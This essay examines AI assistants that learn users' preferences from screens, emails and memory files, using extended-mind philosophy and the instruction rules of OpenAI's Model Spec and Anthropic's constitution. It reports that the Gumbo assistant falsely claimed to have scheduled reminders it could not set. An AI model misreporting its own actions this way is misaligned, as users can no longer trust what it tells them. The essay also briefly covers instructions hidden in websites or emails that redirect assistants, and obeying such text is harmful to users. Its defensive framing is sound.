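In the first evaluation, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% of the statements as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The full system had a Brier score of 0.17, while a version that could not look up earlier statements scored 0.36. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the system's confidence and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better.

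Shaikh and colleagues call the full system well calibrated, but a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have had a Brier score of 0.18, almost as good. In a second study, five people let Gumbo watch their screens for five days. They rated 79% of the sampled statements as accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a system would get by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from underconfidence. The researchers prefer this to overconfidence because it makes an assistant more cautious, but designers should not treat the confidence scores as probabilities.

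The five participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent, and two of them wanted to keep using it. About a fifth of the suggestions were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. All five participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did, so other people might have judged it more harshly.

One mistake in the email study resembles cognitive bloat. The system treated what appeared on the screen as the user's own, so when a participant received a phishing email, it recorded the email's subject as one of the participant's interests, with fairly high confidence. Nobody in the debate about extended minds would count an unwanted email as part of its recipient's mind, since the recipient neither trusted it nor used it.

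A GUM mostly fits the embedded view, because it treats files as evidence about a person and stores its conclusions separately. Given a screenshot of Twin Otto's notes, it could record that he believes the museum is on 51st Street and link that statement to the screenshot. This record would be enough to interpret his walk correctly, even if the entry in his notes were itself the belief.

### Learning from what people accept

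Gumbo's users can rate its suggestions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that builds on GUM statements and also learns from how people respond to its offers of help. Coco treats an offer as correct if the user accepts it and as a mistake if the user rejects it. Coco could avoid all rejections by never offering anything, so it also searches its records for times when it should have helped, such as when a user kept repeating the same operation. It then revises its own instructions.

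Ten people used Coco for a week. Shao and colleagues scored it with a version of the F1 measure:

F1 = 2 × welcome offers / (2 × welcome offers + unwelcome offers + requests for help while Coco was silent)

The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. An assistant would score about 0.515 if it made 10 welcome offers and 10 unwelcome ones, and failed to anticipate 9 requests. The true figure may be lower, because people sometimes want help without asking for it.

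The researchers also tested several models on four kinds of simulated user. One model scored 0.39 when they gave it the description of preferences used to simulate each user, and 0.48 when it learned from examples of when each user wanted help. This suggests that behaviour can be a better guide than a written self-description to when someone wants help. But most of the improvement came from two of the four users. For the user who wanted help only when stuck, the model scored 0.39 both before and after learning. Its false alarm rate, averaged over all four users, rose from 5% to 25%.

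Coco is designed to treat a person mainly as a source of reactions, and to count help as good if the person accepts it. By that standard, each takeaway that Callum accepted would be a success, although he also wants to lose weight. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable behaviour, and they recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what the system has learned.

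People also have preferences about how much an assistant should do without asking. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of five kinds of preference, along with when an assistant should speak, which goals matter most, what style it should use and how it should adapt to different settings. Its example of a preference about asking is a user who always wants the assistant to check before spending more than $50. This user might approve every purchase and still want to be asked, so past approvals could not justify spending without asking.

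### Memories that the assistant keeps

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT can store notes about their users and use them in later conversations. Some tools also let users write standing instructions in a memory file. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed research. Much of the most useful work in the field later began to appear as preprints and company reports, but the instruction stayed in the file, so the tool left this work out for months. The only sign of a problem was that colleagues emailed papers the tool should have found.

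The forgotten line is better described as an old decision that the tool was still acting on than as a standing preference. It comes close to meeting the trust-and-glue conditions, because the tool used it constantly and automatically and Illingworth had once endorsed it. But counting it as a standing preference would imply that Illingworth wanted to miss the papers. Gertler's robot similarly kept following Otto's programming long after he had written it. When Otto himself acts on his entries, he reads them first, so he has a chance to notice that one is out of date.

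Keeping more notes does not necessarily help. Illingworth cites a November 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which two AI models played the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four badges. The models may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that shorter notes work better.

In 2026, Google introduced a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini. This treats memories as belonging to the user, who can take them to a new assistant as Otto could take his notebook to a new doctor. But an assistant's memories can contain its own guesses. A line such as "prefers cheap hotels" could be something the user said, or something the old assistant concluded from one trip. Unless the import records which it was, the new assistant may treat a guess as a request.

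### Instructions or information

AI companies have had to decide whether their models should obey text in a user's files. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains how the spec ranks instructions by authority, depending on whether they come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models or from users.

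Instructions in a file do not carry the user's authority just because the user attached it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version of the Spec, which told models to treat any instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool results as information. One reason is security. OpenAI (2025) warned that an assistant could pursue the wrong goal by following malicious instructions hidden in a website.

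OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Model Spec adds guidance on using memories, files and earlier conversations as evidence of what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. Under the new rules described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), GPT should distinguish what users said from what it inferred about them. It should not turn a single request into a lasting preference, or use information merely because it is available. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

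Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, takes a similar position on documents. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to carry out the user's request.

Neither approach depends on where a person's mind ends. Both would treat an entry in Otto's notebook as information by default, even if it was also one of his beliefs. Otto can still give his notes authority by telling an assistant to follow his packing list, and Illingworth gave the memory file authority by using it for standing instructions.

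The revised Model Spec also distinguishes predicting a decision from making one, a difference that caused trouble for the patient preference predictor. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants GPT to help users reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

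### Answers for five kinds of text

The table applies the four questions about being "part of the person" to five things that an assistant might read.

| What the assistant reads | Is it evidence of what the person wants? | Does it speak with the person's authority? | Is it protected from alteration as the person is? | Do its own interests count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private notebook | Yes, often strong evidence | Only where the person has set it up to give instructions | Perhaps, if the extended mind thesis is true | It has none |
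| A shared document | Yes, once the assistant knows who wrote each part | Only the parts that the person wrote or approved as instructions | No, because the other authors may edit it too | It has none, but the other authors do |
| An advisor's email | Only indirectly, through how the person responds | No, unless the person has adopted the advice or authorized the advisor to act | No, because advisors may revise their own advice | The advisor's interests count |
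| An employer's policy | It helps explain behaviour at work, but shows little about the person's own wishes | No, it has the employer's authority within the job | No, because the employer may change it | The interests of everyone it affects count |
| The assistant's memory file | Yes, but its guesses are weaker evidence than the user's own words | Only for instructions that the user gave or approved | Perhaps, for entries that the user relies on as Otto relies on his notebook | It has none |

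The extended mind thesis could change only two of these twenty answers, the ones about altering the notebook and the memory file. In those cases it matters mainly for harmless corrections made without telling the person, because an assistant has other reasons to avoid most tampering.

Even if a trusted advisor holds some of a client's beliefs, the advisor is free to send a correction, just as Ruth was free to change her mind about Leo. Forging an email from the advisor would be wrong because it would deceive the client and misrepresent the advisor.

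The last column is based on the assumption that an assistant's memory file is only text. If AI systems can have interests, an assistant's interests would be its own and not its user's, just as a waiter's interests are not the customer's.

### Recording who wrote what

An assistant should record who wrote each note, when, and whether it quotes the user or states an inference. That record would have helped with the phishing email, and it would help an assistant that finds "cancel the gym" on a list that a flatmate can edit.

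Labelling each note with its source would also stop an assistant from treating its own guesses as new evidence. Suppose an assistant thinks there is an even chance that a user likes jazz. The user then plays a jazz album, which is three times as likely if they like jazz as if they don't, so the probability rises to 0.75. The assistant saves the note "likes jazz". If it later reads the note and counts it as new evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to 0.90, and a second reading takes it to 0.96, even though the user has played only one album. A label linking the note to the album would keep the probability at 0.75.

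The label needs to cover more than two kinds of author. If an assistant drafts a resolution about exercise and the user accepts it after changing one word, the record should show both the draft and the approval. The date matters too, as Illingworth found. Notes could expire after a time, which is harmless for a reading preference but could be dangerous for a food allergy. Asking the user to review old instructions is safer, though it takes their time.

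A detailed record reduces privacy because it shows when people wrote things, which drafts they rejected and who else was involved. One participant in the email study was a little surprised to see the system name some of their friends. The friends had not agreed to take part, and an assistant that records the author of every message will collect information about many people who never chose to use it.

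### Asking when a note and behaviour conflict

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a case in OpenAI's revised Model Spec that is much like Marta's steak. A user once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake to simply place the order, because that ignores the earlier request, or to refuse, because that gives the earlier request too much weight. OpenAI wants GPT to ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

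This is a sensible answer for one cake, but it doesn't settle what GPT should do if the user asks for a cake every night and calls each one an exception. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples are so easy that they can't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If GPT repeated the question every night, it would be nagging, but if it stopped asking, it would be abandoning the user's earlier request. It could instead ask in the afternoon whether the user still wants the rule. As with Callum's takeaways, the answer is probably a better guide when the food isn't in front of them.

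An assistant can't ask about everything. If a question always gets the right answer, it is worth asking when:

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that "cancel the gym" is a current instruction, and that cancelling by mistake would mean two hours on the phone for the user. The expected loss is 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes, so the assistant should ask if a question takes half a minute. If it is only 70% sure which song the user wants, but skipping the wrong one takes ten seconds, the expected loss is 3 seconds and it should play the song without asking.

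KIberblick gives a similar example from the Model Spec, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one when the bank details have changed. The invoice may look like earlier ones, but a mistake could send the whole payment to a thief.

If an assistant asks questions often, people may also start to approve its requests without reading them. How often it should ask depends on the person. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may find a repeated question distressing, or give a different answer each time. The assistant may then need to rely on an arrangement the person made earlier with someone they trust.

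### Announcing edits

An assistant may correct a map without asking but should ask before changing a diary. In either case, it should show what it changed and keep the earlier version. If Twin Otto's assistant corrected the 51st Street address in his map, he could then see the old address and restore it if he had a reason to.

Otto might forget a pop-up message within the hour, so the assistant would have to put the notice next to the entry, where he would see it when he next looked up the museum. Announcements also have to be true. Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, although it had no access to the computer's notifications. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now forbids GPT to make unsupported claims about what it has saved, deleted or forgotten.

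The main drawbacks are too many notifications and the preservation of things the user wanted to delete. A user who relies on a map with thousands of entries will not want a message about each correction, so a list they can open when they choose would be better. If Otto removes an entry about a painful quarrel, he probably doesn't want the assistant to keep it as an earlier version, so he needs a way to erase the history as well.

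### Watching people in order to protect them

An assistant can follow the rules above without knowing which notes are parts of its user's mind. To give extended minds special protection, it would have to find out, and the monitoring involved could take a long time.

Suppose the assistant wants good evidence that Otto accepts his notebook entries automatically, checking fewer than one in twenty. If he checked exactly one in twenty, at random, the probability of seeing him use *n* entries without checking any would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 59. If he used one entry a week, the assistant would have to watch him for more than a year. It would also have to watch more than the notebook, because he might check an address by phoning his daughter.

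Shaikh and colleagues observed that this kind of watching can be hard to resist once it proves useful. Their system's suggestions improved with more data, and some participants began offering it more despite their earlier worries. Two participants sometimes forgot it was running. Another said they would never have installed it if they hadn't known and trusted the researcher.

To protect privacy, the system checks whether recording something would fit the norms of the setting where the person shared it, an idea the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. OpenAI's revised Model Spec uses the same idea. In an example KIberblick reports, a user has told GPT that she is pregnant, and GPT should not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

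In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violations of their privacy. One participant in the screen study was uncomfortable that the system had saved inferences on sensitive topics. The system had treated the participant's discussion of those topics with other people as permission to record them. But someone who tells a friend about an illness has not agreed to let a computer record it. The check also has to process the information before it can exclude it.

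Running the system on the user's own computer removes part of the danger. Coco's observer can run on a single consumer graphics card, and in the week-long study the researchers received only counts of accepted offers, rejected offers and requests for help. But local storage doesn't protect someone from a partner who knows the password or an employer who owns the computer. Shao and colleagues warn that others could misuse the technology for surveillance, and call for consent that users can withdraw.

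Palermos has proposed a stricter protection, under which only the owner could access data that forms part of an extended mind. Its advantage is that it would make a person's notes as private as their memories. Nobody can search Inga's memory for the museum's address, but a company that stores Otto's notes could read them all.

Owner-only access raises a difficulty when Otto wants help. If it means he can't let anyone else in, an assistant would be forbidden to look up an address for him, and his daughter couldn't check his list of medicines. If he may grant access, the rule becomes a strong requirement of consent. That is easier to defend, but people often consent to terms they haven't read, and Otto may be unable to keep track of what he has allowed.

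Shared notes are another problem, because Otto and his twin Ingo rely on the same notebook and neither is its only owner. The proposal also needs a way to identify protected data without monitoring how people use their files. People could mark their private files, but some would forget, so new notes could be private until their owner shared them.

The extended mind thesis could create a loophole in an owner-only rule. A company might argue that its assistant works so closely with Otto that it has become part of his mind, so when the assistant reads his notes, only Otto has had access to them. This would be a poor excuse if the company could retrieve what the assistant read or change how the assistant used it. To close the loophole, the rule would have to apply to anyone who controls the assistant, whether or not the assistant is part of Otto.
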